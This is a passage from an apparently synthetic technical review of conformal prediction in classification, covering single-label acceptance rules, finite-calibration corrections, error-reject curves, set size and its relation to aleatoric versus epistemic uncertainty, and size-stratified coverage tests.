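At α = 0.01, coverage is 99% but only 95% of the accepted answers are right. At α = 0.64, coverage is 36% but 90% of the accepted answers are right. The rows for 0.04 and 0.64 accept the same inputs, because two-class LAC amounts to a cutoff on the top probability. The best rule in the earlier calculation accepted exactly these inputs too.

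No row has both empty and two-label sets because, with two classes, any LAC cutoff rules out one or the other. The example with 20 empty sets and 380 two-label sets would therefore have to use a different score, such as one based on distances.

### Correcting for a finite calibration set

Several earlier papers had accepted single-label sets in this way, but with different formulas for the error rate. According to Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, none of these formulas was correct for the setting in which it was used. Linusson and colleagues in 2016 and Bortolussi and colleagues in 2019 came closest. They used the formula for σ given above, which is exact when the true label of each case arrives before the next prediction and random numbers break ties between scores. But both groups calibrated once and then reused the threshold, and the long-run miss rate may then be above α.

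Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues correct for this by running the method at a stricter level,

α̃ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h),

where h is the number of calibration cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate is then at most α. For α = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration cases, the margin is 0.039, so the user has to run the method at 0.011. With 500 cases the margin is 0.055, which is more than the whole error level, and no setting meets the request.

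The bound on the error rate among accepted cases keeps the original α in the numerator and uses the set counts at the stricter level. If 40% of sets have one label and none are empty, the bound is 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues print α̃ in the numerator instead, which would give 2.8%, but their own definition of validity doesn't support that. A user should expect an error rate of about 2.8% on average, but 2.8% is not a bound that holds with 95% probability.

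*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) uses the exact Beta distribution of coverage, which gives a much smaller margin. For the same request with 1,000 calibration cases, it allows a level of about 0.039 instead of 0.011. With 500 cases, it allows about 0.034, while the other formula allows no level.

Zwart also recommends counting the wrong single-label sets in a second group of labelled cases that aren't used to choose the threshold. This takes more labelled data, but it lets a hospital estimate how often a single-label answer is wrong for patients whose tumour is malignant. To apply the formula to these patients, the hospital would need the share of malignant cases with empty sets, which it can't calculate because it doesn't know which new cases are malignant. Linusson and colleagues assume that this share is zero, which gives a cautious estimate. The problem doesn't arise for groups that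 the hospital can observe, such as men and women, because it can calibrate and count sets separately for each.

A separate count can also show when the calibration data no longer apply. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five classifiers for chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. On test data from the original source, a naive Bayes classifier gave every patient a single-label set, and 98.4% of these sets were right. The formula would have put the error rate at 10% instead of 1.6%, because it sets coverage equal to the target. On hospital records from another source, coverage fell to between 20.6% and 24.7% for the five classifiers, so the formula's miss rate of 10% would have been greatly understated.

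### Error-reject curves

An error-reject curve plots the error rate among accepted cases against the share of cases rejected, with one point for each error level α. A user with a limit on either quantity can read off the best available value of the other. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues estimate the error rate for n new cases as (nα − e)/s, where e is the number of empty sets and s the number of single-label sets. The estimate needs no labels for the new cases, but it can be unreliable in small samples. For example, it is negative with 100 cases, α = 0.05 and seven empty sets.

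Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues plotted error rate against reject rate for three public datasets. The first dataset labels chemicals as biodegradable or not, and the score for each candidate label was based on the distance to the nearest training example with that label. At most about 40% of the sets had one label at any error level, so a user would have to reject at least about 60% of the cases. Some reject rates also occurred at two different error rates. In the table above, two error levels with the same reject rate accept the same inputs, but with the distance score they can accept different ones. When two levels have the same reject rate, the researchers advise taking the smaller α because it gives the lower error rate.

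In the second dataset, a random forest sorted emails into spam and legitimate mail. It could reach very low error rates, but perhaps only by rejecting more emails than a user would tolerate. The third dataset covered housing in California, and they retrained the classifier as labels arrived in batches. The estimates became noisy at large error levels, probably because many sets were empty, which left few cases to accept. All these curves plot the formula's estimates, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not test the formula against counted errors.

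### Whether empty sets indicate novelty

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues reject an input with a two-label set as ambiguous and one with an empty set as novel. They take the terms "ambiguity rejection" and "novelty rejection" from a survey, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues' *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). Ambiguity rejection is meant for inputs where the classes overlap or the training labels are unreliable, while novelty rejection is meant for inputs unlike the training data, because they are rare or conditions have changed. If set size separated the two, a user could respond to each differently, for example by ordering another test for an ambiguous scan and checking the scanner after a novel one.

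This reading suits the distance score. An input far from every training example fits both labels poorly, so its set tends to be empty. An input close to examples of both classes fits both labels, so its set tends to contain both.

Counting two-label sets as ambiguous and empty sets as novel does not suit LAC. Suppose a two-class classifier gives squirrel and marmot a probability of 0.50 each for some photograph. At a cutoff of 0.45 the set contains both labels, so the photograph counts as ambiguous. At a cutoff of 0.55 the set is empty, so the same photograph counts as novel, even though the user has only picked a larger α. At any given α, two-class LAC can produce empty sets or two-label sets but not both, so either all the rejected cases count as novel or all count as ambiguous.

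MAPIE's *Set prediction example in the binary classification setting*, a tutorial for a conformal prediction software library, shows this on simulated data. The data form two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class, and the classifier is right 89.1% of the time. With a coverage target below that accuracy, some points near the border between the clouds have empty sets. With a higher target, sets near the border have both labels instead. So the empty sets appear where the classes are hardest to tell apart. (The tutorial advises against prediction sets for two-class problems and recommends calibrating the probabilities instead.)

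An empty LAC set can still be a sign that an input is unfamiliar. In Chau and colleagues' tests with a ten-class network, images from other datasets got empty sets more often than ordinary images did. But an empty set alone doesn't show whether the input is unfamiliar or just ambiguous between known classes, and an unfamiliar input can also get a confident single label.

### Three or more classes

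When there are more than two classes, a set with several labels can also miss the true one. These misses use up part of α, so fewer are left for the single-label sets:

σ = (α − share empty − share with several labels that miss) / share single-label.

A user can't observe the third term in the numerator without labels. Leaving it out gives the two-class formula as an upper bound. Suppose α = 0.05 and, of 1,000 sets, 600 have one label, 20 are empty and 380 have several labels. The bound is 5%, as before. If 10 of the 380 multi-label sets miss the true label, only 20 single-label answers are wrong, and the actual rate is 3.3%. The bound is useless when single-label sets are rare. If α = 0.10, 8% of sets have one label and none are empty, the bound is 125%.

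Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest splitting a problem with many classes into two-class problems, each separating one class from all the others. The formula then applies to each problem, but several classifiers may assign the same input to their own classes, so the user needs a rule for resolving such conflicts. In *Multi-class Classification with Reject Option and Performance Guarantees using Conformal Prediction*, García-Galindo and colleagues (2024) developed a method that estimates accuracy or recall at a given reject rate, and found its estimates reliable on six datasets.

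The view is also harder to defend when there are many classes. A two-label set rules out nothing if there are two classes but 998 labels if there are a thousand. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe a prediction set as a partial rejection, which rejects only the labels outside the set. A user who discards every set with more than one label needs a good reason, such as having a system that must act on a single label.

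### Making single-label sets more common

LAC minimises the average number of labels, which is the wrong goal for a user who does have such a reason. A method designed to produce single-label sets may do better by making some of the other sets larger. Gangrade and colleagues similarly call least ambiguous classification a different problem from deciding which cases to answer.

Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, built a nonconformity score for this purpose. Their method, SOCOP, starts from the goal of minimising

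P(size > 1) + λ · (average size)

at the required coverage. Each label in a set costs λ, and having more than one label costs an extra 1, however many there are. The calibrated threshold acts as the highest price worth paying for each unit of probability that the set gains.

For the photograph with probabilities of 0.48, 0.25, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.04, let λ = 0.5. Going from one label to two adds 1.5 to the penalty and 0.25 to the set's probability, a ratio of 6.0. Going from one label to three adds 2.0 and 0.39, a ratio of only 5.1, because the third label adds just 0.5 to the penalty once the set has lost its single-label status. As the threshold rises, the set therefore jumps from one label to three and never has exactly two.

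Wang and colleagues compared the methods at 95% coverage, averaging over 100 random splits of the data. They used separate data to choose a λ where the trade-off between the two goals looked favourable. TissueMNIST contains microscope images of kidney cells in eight classes, and MMLU consists of exam questions with four options. Each entry in the table gives the share of single-label sets, followed by the average set size.

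| Data and model | LAC | SOCOP | SOCOP with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 53.4%, 2.27 | 63.0%, 2.48 | 75.1%, 249.5 |
| ImageNet, ViT-h-14 | 77.6%, 1.29 | 82.5%, 1.36 | 86.5%, 136.2 |
| TissueMNIST, ResNet-50 | 21.2%, 2.65 | 36.2%, 2.85 | 43.8%, 4.93 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5%, 2.43 | 41.3%, 2.48 | 45.6%, 2.63 |

With ResNet152, SOCOP gave a single label to almost 10% more of the images than LAC did, while the average set grew by about a fifth of a label. On TissueMNIST, the gain was 15 percentage points for the same increase in size. Producing more single labels also led to slightly more large sets. Users who can handle two labels, for instance by having two employees check one each, can change the goal to avoiding sets of three or more.

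A method that produces more single-label sets doesn't necessarily produce more reliable ones. Almost no sets were empty in these experiments, so for ResNet152 the error rate among single-label sets is at most 0.05/0.534, or 9.4%, with LAC and 7.9% with SOCOP. The true rates may be below these bounds by different amounts, so the bounds don't show which method's single labels are more often right.

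With λ = 0, only the share of single-label sets matters. Wang and colleagues proved that every input then gets either its top label or the full list of labels, depending on whether its top probability clears a calibrated cutoff. This is why the average set on ImageNet had about 250 labels, with a quarter of the images getting all 1,000. A full list always contains the true label, so the two-class formula becomes exact again, and about 7% of ResNet152's single-label answers were wrong. The decision rule is Chow's, except that conformal calibration sets the cutoff instead of a penalty for rejection. If only single-label sets count, the best prediction sets contain no more information than the top label and a decision to accept or reject it. A user who prefers a λ above zero has accepted that the sizes of the other sets matter too.

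## Whether set size reflects ambiguous data or a model's ignorance

A user who defers a case because its prediction set has several labels still has to decide what would help. If the photograph is ambiguous, the museum needs a better one, and a zoologist may not do any better than the classifier. If the classifier was trained on too few marmots, a zoologist can answer at once, and more labelled marmots would improve the classifier. The same issue arises in active learning, where a team chooses which unlabelled cases to pay people to label. Paying for labels on ambiguous cases is mostly a waste if the training data already covers that kind of case well.

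Set size can guide these decisions only if it reflects one kind of uncertainty more than the other. Researchers have often assumed that it reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data.

### Set size and the number of labels people give

Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, tested this assumption by checking whether people disagree more about the labels of images with larger sets. They trained eight standard image networks from scratch on four datasets, built LAC, APS and RAPS sets, and counted the distinct human labels for each image. They describe the datasets as having 5 to 50 annotators per image. For each dataset, they chose the error level with the lowest ratio of average set size to coverage, which was 0.10 for ImageNet-ReaL and 0.05 for the others.

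The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures rank the images identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Each range covers all eight networks and all three scores.

| Dataset | Images | Share with two or more human labels | Set size and number of human labels | Set size and softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | small photographs, 10 classes | 56.2% | 0.018 to 0.256 | 0.091 to 0.614 |
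| MLRSNet | aerial and satellite images, 46 classes | 97.2% | −0.025 to 0.066 | 0.253 to 0.903 |
| FER+ | faces, classified by emotion | 69.8% | 0.168 to 0.409 | 0.785 to 0.935 |
| ImageNet-ReaL | photographs, 1,000 classes | 15.8% | 0.316 to 0.364 | 0.814 to 0.953 |

Most of the correlations between set size and human labels are weak. Hagos and Lundström conclude that users should not treat set size uncritically as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. These weak correlations are consistent with the upper bound on entropy that Correia and colleagues derived, because that bound concerns averages over many inputs.

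Set size correlates much more strongly with softmax entropy, as expected, because the sets are built from softmax probabilities. On FER+ and ImageNet-ReaL, set size preserved most of the classifier's ranking of the images by uncertainty, so the mismatch with people must come mainly from the classifier's probabilities rather than the conformal step. Hagos and Lundström did not compare softmax entropy directly with the human labels, which would have shown how much the conformal step lost.

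### Ties among LAC sets

On CIFAR-10H, even the correlation between LAC set size and softmax entropy was at most 0.391. The LAC sets there averaged 1.036 labels. If none were empty and none had more than two labels, then 96.4% of the images tied at one label. With so many ties, set size can't have a high rank correlation with any detailed measure. If a share p of the sets have two labels and the rest have one, the highest possible correlation with a measure that has no ties is

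√(3p(1 − p)),

which is 0.32 for p = 0.036. The table compares this ceiling with the results for four of the networks.

| Network | Average LAC size | Ceiling | Correlation with softmax entropy | Correlation with number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 1.062 | 0.42 | 0.391 | 0.125 |
| ResNet18 | 1.040 | 0.34 | 0.326 | 0.131 |
| DenseNet161 | 1.011 | 0.18 | 0.157 | 0.056 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.006 | 0.13 | 0.091 | 0.018 |

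For most networks the correlation with softmax entropy is close to the ceiling, so ties account for nearly all of its weakness. The correlation with human labels is well below the ceiling. (The human counts have ties too, so the ceiling is only approximate for them.)

Hagos and Lundström also left empty sets out of the correlations, which removed some of the images on which the networks were least certain.

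Ties don't explain the results for APS, whose sets averaged 1.344 labels on CIFAR-10H. For every network, APS set size had a correlation of at least 0.536 with softmax entropy but at most 0.256 with the number of human labels.

### What the human labels measure

A count of distinct labels is a noisy measure of ambiguity, especially with 50 annotators. If each annotator picks a wrong label by accident 1.6% of the time, about 55% of clear images will have at least two distinct labels. That is almost the share Hagos and Lundström found in CIFAR-10H. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) describes one such image, an apparently easy picture of a frog that two annotators labelled as a horse or a deer. The count is also two whether the annotators split 49 to 1 or 25 to 25.

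The entropy of the votes does distinguish these cases, at 0.10 nats for the first and 0.69 for the second. Hagos and Lundström repeated the comparison using entropy on the two datasets that record individual votes. The correlations rose only slightly, to between 0.025 and 0.269 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.191 and 0.457 on FER+. Some noise remains because a rank correlation gives the order of the easy images as much weight as the order of the hard ones, and the order of the easy images depends largely on stray votes.

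The near-zero result on MLRSNet is weak evidence about ambiguity, because the dataset's labels do not record disagreement between annotators. In *MLRSNet* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), each image has one of 46 scene categories and a list of the objects visible in it, drawn from 60 labels that are not mutually exclusive. About 50 annotators shared the work of labelling the whole dataset. *Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022) reports an average of 5.0 labels per image. Hagos and Lundström show an example labelled airplane, airport, buildings, cars, pavement and trees. They argue that people who had to choose one label for an airport might reasonably choose either airport or airplane. That is true of those two labels, which are also scene categories. But pavement and trees are not scene categories, so a clear picture can have six labels when only one or two of them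 are possible answers for the classifier.

The labels in ImageNet-ReaL have a similar problem, and another that could raise the correlation. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five raters judged whether each of up to eight candidate labels was present in the picture. A photograph of a desk with a laptop on it can therefore have two labels that nobody disputes. The raters did not review about half of the 50,000 photographs, because a group of image models had all agreed with the original label. Photographs that are easy for networks thus kept a single label automatically, which would produce some correlation with set size even if human judgement played no part. The label counts also appear to be incomplete. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) annotated the same photographs more thoroughly and found that 33.3% had several valid labels and about 12%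 of the original labels were wrong.

FER+ is the fairest test of the four. Each tagger had to choose a single emotion for each face, so different labels do mean disagreement, and the LAC sets averaged 1.526 labels, so their sizes varied. LAC set size correlated with the entropy of the votes at 0.404 to 0.457. The underlying relationship may be somewhat stronger, because ten taggers only roughly show how people would vote. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016), which introduced the dataset, reports that the majority among five taggers matched the majority among all ten on only about 67% of the faces. APS set size correlated less with vote entropy than LAC set size did, although it correlated more with softmax entropy.

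### Training and calibration on majority votes

Classifiers usually learn from one label per image, often the one that most annotators chose, which hides disagreement. Suppose that 60% of people call a certain kind of dusk photograph a squirrel and 40% call it a marmot. A classifier that predicts majority labels perfectly would give squirrel a probability of 1 for every such photograph, so its prediction set would contain only that label. The set would always contain the majority label, as calibration requires, but it would contain a randomly chosen annotator's answer only 60% of the time. The networks that Hagos and Lundström trained were mostly well calibrated, with a median calibration error of 0.024, but a network can be well calibrated against single labels and still not reflect disagreement among annotators.

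Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured the effect on photographs of skin conditions, which dermatologists often disagree about. They calibrated the sets on majority labels for 72% coverage, but coverage of the labels the experts actually gave was 10% lower on average. The researchers note that gathering more opinions would often not settle such disagreements.

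Language models' set sizes also correlate only weakly with human disagreement. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, studied the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They averaged LAC set sizes over groups of models and compared these averages with the entropy of human answers. The correlations were between 0.25 and 0.38 on 1,000 sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, and between −0.02 and 0.18 on 1,000 pairs from MNLI, a more varied dataset.

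They also compared set size with the entropy of the models' own probabilities, which the image study did not do. For the smaller models on SNLI at α = 0.10, the correlation with human entropy was 0.376 for set size and 0.390 for the entropy of the models' probabilities. The conformal step therefore weakened the correlation only slightly, and the models' probabilities were already a poor guide to human disagreement.

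Confident errors partly explain why set size was a poor guide to human disagreement. The models made more errors on the sentence pairs that divided people, but set size does not reveal errors made with confidence. The share of models that got a pair wrong was a better guide. For the smaller models on MNLI, its correlation with human entropy was 0.117, compared with close to zero for set size. However, a user can't calculate that share for a new case because it requires the correct answer.

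If majority labels hide disagreement, training on the full distribution of votes should help set size reflect it. Mickus and colleagues tried this on a dataset of short texts, each with five judgements of whether it was positive, negative or neutral. For the larger models at α = 0.05, the correlation between set size and human entropy rose from 0.139 to 0.190. At α = 0.20, it was negative with either kind of training. Empty sets, which are more common at higher α, may have caused this, but Mickus and colleagues suspect the small size of the dataset, because the negative correlation disappeared when they used all the data.

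### Radio galaxies

Another remedy is to train on the majority labels but calibrate with the votes. Stutz and colleagues call this Monte Carlo conformal prediction. For each calibration image, the method repeatedly draws a label at random from the distribution of expert opinions, so an image that divided the experts 60 to 40 counts sometimes as one class and sometimes as the other. Images on which experts disagree then move the threshold towards larger sets.

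*Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* applied the method to 1,256 images of galaxies that emit jets of radio-bright material. Astronomers sort these galaxies into FRI galaxies, which fade towards the edges, FRII galaxies, which have bright spots at the ends, and hybrids. Each image had an average of 4.7 labels, counting those from eight experts and the dataset's original labels. The paper compared set size at 87% coverage with two other measures of uncertainty, the entropy of the experts' labels and the entropy of predictions from a Bayesian neural network. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, so it can make different predictions for the same image. The entropy of its averaged predictions combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

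Set size had a correlation of 0.30 with expert entropy and 0.15 with the Bayesian network's entropy. The astronomers suggest that conformal prediction and the Bayesian network capture fundamentally different aspects of uncertainty. But if both correlations come from the test set of about 157 images, each has a margin of error of about 0.15, so the difference between them could be chance. Two noisy measures of the same quantity can also correlate weakly, and set size is a very coarse measure when there are only three classes.

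The human labels also had a bias that more annotators might not remove. Several experts said they chose FRII whenever the image was too blurred to tell, so faint galaxies often got a unanimous vote from people who were all unsure. These votes probably also made the calibration scores bunch together. At 84% coverage almost every set had one label, but at 85% a significant proportion had two or three, so the same galaxy could look certain or highly uncertain depending on one percentage point of coverage. The astronomers recommend asking experts how confident they are and weighting the labels by their answers.

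### Why one set of probabilities cannot show ignorance

The annotator studies test whether set size reflects ambiguity. Whether set size can also reveal a model's ignorance is partly a mathematical question. Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that a classifier's softmax probabilities are a single estimate of the true label distribution. They can represent aleatoric uncertainty but not how far the estimate may be from that distribution.

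Suppose a classifier labels photographs as either squirrel or marmot, and two versions of it fit the training data equally well. They agree about photograph E but disagree about photograph F.

| Photograph | Probability of marmot, version 1 | Probability of marmot, version 2 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.0625 |

In photograph E the uncertainty is aleatoric, because both versions assign a 30% probability to marmots in such pictures. In F much of it is epistemic, because the training data don't determine which version is right. A classifier that outputs the average of the two versions' probabilities gives 0.70 and 0.30 for both photographs. Split conformal prediction receives only these numbers, so it returns the same set for both. The p-value summaries that Chau and colleagues propose would also be identical, since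 they depend on the same probabilities and calibration scores.

### Full conformal prediction and formability

Full conformal prediction, an older and much slower version of the method, can treat the two photographs differently because it retrains the classifier on each new case. To decide whether marmot belongs in the set, it goes through these steps:

1. Add the new photograph to the calibration cases, with marmot as a trial label.
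2. Fine-tune the classifier on all of these cases.
3. Recompute the calibration scores and the cutoff.
4. Keep marmot if its new probability is at least the new cutoff.

It then repeats the process for every other label. The coverage guarantee is the same as for split conformal prediction, but with a thousand classes, each photograph requires a thousand rounds of fine-tuning.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, studied how readily a classifier can be fitted to a trial label. Their measure, formability, is the label's probability after fine-tuning on the calibration cases and the trial case, minus its probability after fine-tuning on the calibration cases alone. The trial case should have little effect on a classifier trained on many similar photographs, but a classifier trained on none can easily be fitted to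 any label.

For a Bayesian model, formability has an exact relationship to epistemic uncertainty. Such a model averages over all the versions of the classifier that fit the data, weighting each by how plausible it is. Let p be the probability that a version gives to the trial label, and w the weighted average of p. By Bayes' rule, adding the trial case multiplies each version's weight by p/w, so versions that expected the label gain weight. The new average is E[p²]/w, and therefore

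formability = E[p²]/w − w = (E[p²] − w²)/w = Var(p)/w.

The variance of p measures how much the plausible versions disagree, which is a standard definition of epistemic uncertainty. Formability is this variance divided by the predicted probability of the label.

For photograph F, the trial label marmot changes the weights of the two versions from 1/2 each to 1/12 and 11/12. This raises the probability of marmot from 0.30 to 0.51, an increase of 0.0625/0.30 ≈ 0.21. For photograph E, both versions gave the trial label the same probability, so the weights and the probability stay the same. If the cutoff is 0.40 and hardly moves, split conformal prediction returns squirrel alone for both photographs. Full conformal prediction returns squirrel alone for E but both labels for F.

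The difference in size between a full set and a split set therefore contains information about ignorance that is missing from the split set. It is not a pure measure of ignorance, though. Fine-tuning on the calibration cases also improves the classifier, which tends to make the full sets smaller, and the trial case can shift the cutoff. Zargarbashi and colleagues write the margin by which a label passes the cutoff as

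full margin = split margin + adaptation + formability − cutoff shift,

where adaptation is the effect of fine-tuning on the calibration cases alone. With little data, formability can dominate and let wrong labels into the full set. With more data it fades, as epistemic uncertainty should, and full sets can become smaller than split ones. They saw this change on CIFAR-10 and on a network of scientific papers as they added calibration cases.

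They also built a simulation in which ambiguity rises while ignorance falls. Three clouds of points, one for each class, moved towards a common centre, which increased both the overlap between classes and the amount of data near the centre. The softmax probabilities at the centre stayed at one third each, so their entropy did not change, but the estimate of epistemic uncertainty based on formability fell.

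Because set size counts whole labels, the gap discards most of this information. If the trial label had raised marmot's probability only to 0.39 in the example, the full set would still have one label and the gap would be zero. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore recommend summing the estimated variances for all the labels instead of using sets, which gives 0.125 for photograph F and 0 for E.

On many image and graph benchmarks, this sum was about as good as the best existing methods at detecting a network's errors. This is only indirect evidence that the sum measures ignorance, because ambiguous inputs cause errors too. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a more direct test, and an older measure based on the same kind of refitting did better on it. The exact formula applies only to Bayesian models. For ordinary networks, fine-tuning gives an approximation that depends on how well each refit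 converges.

### Building epistemic uncertainty into the sets

Other researchers construct prediction sets from a model that already represents its own ignorance. Javanmardi and colleagues use a credal set, which is a set of plausible label distributions, often taken from several separately trained networks. They look for the smallest prediction set that reaches the target coverage under every distribution in the credal set. For example, if label A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1, the set of A and B has at least 90% coverage whichever distribution is correct.

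Their method includes labels at random with chosen probabilities, so that it can meet the coverage target exactly. For photograph E at 90% coverage, it always includes squirrel and includes marmot two thirds of the time, for an average size of 1.67. For photograph F, it has to reach 90% whichever version of the classifier is right. The smallest sets that do this include each label 90% of the time, for an average size of 1.80. The sets therefore grow with the model's ignorance even when the average probabilities stay the same. Javanmardi and colleagues also prove that a narrower credal set never requires a larger prediction set.

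This guarantee holds for every input only if the credal set contains the true distribution. Where that is uncertain, calibration uses inputs with known label distributions, which in practice usually come from several annotators' votes. Stray votes and annotators' shared habits, such as choosing FRII for blurred galaxies, can then affect these sets too.

EPICSCORE (Cabezas et al., 2025) adjusts an existing nonconformity score with a Bayesian model of the score's epistemic uncertainty, so prediction sets can grow where the model has little data. A large set may still be due to ambiguity, ignorance or both, and its size alone won't show which. *CREDO* (2026) applies to models that predict a number and return an interval instead of a set of labels. It splits each interval's width into noise in the data, the model's lack of knowledge, and the extra width that calibration adds. Users can then see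 whether collecting more data is likely to narrow a wide interval.

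## How to test whether set sizes adapt to difficulty

Methods such as EPICSCORE are designed to give larger prediction sets to inputs on which the classifier is less reliable. Testing whether they succeed requires a way to tell hard inputs from easy ones and a criterion for how their sets should differ. Researchers use "adaptivity" for two such criteria. In *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, Karimi and Samavi (2024) call them adaptivity in set size, which means that harder inputs get larger sets, and adaptivity in coverage, which means that the sets contain the true label at the target rate at every level of difficulty.

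### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose a classifier assigns each photograph one of five labels, and the target coverage is 90%. Three quarters of the photographs are easy. Method A returns all five labels for a random 90% of the photographs and an empty set for the rest. Method B returns one label for each easy photograph and two for each hard one.

| Method | Average size, easy | Average size, hard | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard |
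|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 4.5 | 90% | 90% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 100% | 60% |

Both methods have 90% marginal coverage. Method A passes the coverage test, but its set sizes say nothing about difficulty. Method B passes the size test, but its sets miss the true label of 40% of the hard photographs. (The area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which Chau and colleagues used, measures something else again: how well a ranking puts the classifier's errors first.)

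In a sensible method, the two properties often occur together, because a hard input usually needs more labels to reach 90% coverage. That may be why researchers tend not to separate the two tests. But a method can enlarge the sets for hard inputs by too little, as B does, and only the coverage test will detect this.

### Coverage within each set size

*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* proposed a coverage test that needs no separate measure of difficulty. An evaluator groups labelled test cases by the size of their prediction sets and calculates the coverage in each group, which is called size-stratified coverage. The size-stratified coverage violation, or SSCV, is the largest gap between any group's coverage and the target:

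SSCV = max over groups of |coverage in the group − (1 − α)|.

The table shows 1,000 photographs, a classifier with ten labels, and a target of 90%.

| Labels in the set | Photographs | Sets with the true label | Coverage | Gap from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 522 | 87% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 250 | 240 | 96% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 100 | 94 | 94% | 0.04 |
| 4 or 5 | 50 | 44 | 88% | 0.02 |

The SSCV is 0.06 because the coverage of the two-label sets exceeds the target by that much. Some researchers instead report the lowest coverage in any size group, which is 87% here.

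The paper reports this test for ResNet-152 on ImageNet. The table gives the coverage and number of images in each group for APS, and for RAPS at each of three penalty strengths for labels ranked below fifth.

| Labels in the set | APS | RAPS, λ = 0.001 | RAPS, λ = 0.1 | RAPS, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 88% of 11,627 | 88% of 11,539 | 92% of 10,476 | 93% of 10,027 |
| 2 or 3 | 91% of 3,687 | 91% of 3,702 | 93% of 3,845 | 94% of 3,922 |
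| 4 to 6 | 91% of 1,239 | 91% of 1,290 | 89% of 4,221 | 83% of 6,051 |
| 7 to 10 | 93% of 688 | 93% of 765 | 71% of 1,436 | no sets |
| 11 to 100 | 94% of 2,207 | 93% of 2,604 | 59% of 22 | no sets |
| 101 to 1,000 | 97% of 552 | 90% of 100 | no sets | no sets |

APS coverage rose with set size, from 88% to 97%. According to the paper, APS gave hard pictures too much coverage and easy ones too little, and a light penalty made coverage more even.

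By my arithmetic-free reading of the same columns, APS and the heaviest penalty have the same SSCV, 0.07, for opposite reasons.

With APS, the gap comes from a group of 552 pictures whose sets contained the true label too often. With λ = 1, it comes from a group of 6,051 pictures whose sets missed the true label too often, which most users would mind far more. SSCV counts gaps in either direction the same way, although too much coverage can contribute at most α to the score.

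This cap lets some impractical methods score well. Wang and colleagues measured SSCV at 95% coverage for a method that gives every ImageNet picture either one label or all 1,000. The SSCV was only 0.050, because the full list has 100% coverage, which is 0.050 above the target. When they tuned RAPS to minimise SSCV, its SSCV was 0.031, but its average set grew from about 3.2 labels to 8.6.

The pattern that the RAPS paper found for APS can also reverse when the data change. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested three families of models that match images to written class names, using drawings of ImageNet's classes. The coverage target was 90%, but APS sets of more than 100 labels contained the true label only 59% to 85% of the time. Single-label sets contained it 89.4% of the time for one family and more than 90% for the other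 two. Few drawings had such large sets, so the exact figures for them are uncertain, but their coverage was below the target in all three families.

### Why equal coverage across sizes is not enough

If a method has conditional coverage at the 90% level, every input has 90% coverage, and so does every group of inputs whose sets have the same size. A method that fails the SSCV test therefore can't have conditional coverage.

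The reverse does not hold, because a group can mix inputs with very different coverage. In the earlier example with exact probabilities, LAC gave every input one label, and coverage was 100% on the easy inputs and 50% on the hard ones. All the sets fall into one size group with 90% coverage, so the SSCV is zero.

The implication also requires the size of each set to depend only on the input, which is not true of randomised APS. Suppose an input has two possible labels with true probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. To reach 90% coverage, the oracle returns only the top label half of the time and both labels the other half. Coverage for this input is 90% overall, but 80% when the set has one label and 100% when it has two. The RAPS paper used randomised sets, so this effect probably contributed to the low coverage of its smallest APS sets. It can't explain the 97% coverage of sets with more than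 100 labels, because adding or removing one label hardly changes the coverage of such large sets.

According to the same paper, conditional coverage is the wrong goal for problems that a good enough classifier could solve almost perfectly, because it would force even a perfect classifier to return some empty sets. The paper's suggested alternative is to require at least the target coverage at every set size. Taken literally, this requirement rules out empty sets, because their coverage is always zero, but the paper groups empty sets with single-label sets.

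### How one case can decide the score

Adding one photograph with a seven-label set to the table of 1,000 barely changes marginal coverage, but it creates a new group of one. If the set misses the true label, the group's coverage is 0%, which is 90 points below the target, and the SSCV jumps from 0.06 to 0.90. If the set contains the true label, the group's coverage is 100%, and the SSCV still rises to 0.10.

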